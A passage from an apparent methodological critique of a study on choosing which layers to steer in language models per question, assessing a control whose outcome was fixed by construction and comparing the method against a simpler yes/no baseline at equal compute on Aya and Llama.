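Nelwan and Wicaksono ran a control whose outcome was settled beforehand. They tested whether different questions benefit from steering at different layers, or whether only the direction of the answer matters. For each question, they found the best of the 4,960 sets of three layers, then tried the best set from another question with the same answer. Each question's own set did better on average in all 12 cases. But the other question's set was among the 4,960 that the question's own set had already beaten or tied, so it could not have done better. Only the size of the gap is informative, because it shows how much is lost by using another question's layers.

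Their comparison with a simpler method is much more useful. Their own method predicts which layers to steer for each question. The simpler one predicts only whether the answer should be "yes" or "no" and then uses one of two fixed sets of layers. With three layers, their method won only 4 of 24 comparisons, and they acknowledge in the abstract that the simpler method accounts for much of the benefit. However, the simpler method benefited from a larger search. Finding its two sets by trying every combination took 155 times as many model runs as preparing theirs. When they gave both methods the same number of runs, the simpler one still won all 12 comparisons on the Aya model but lost 8 of 12 on Llama.
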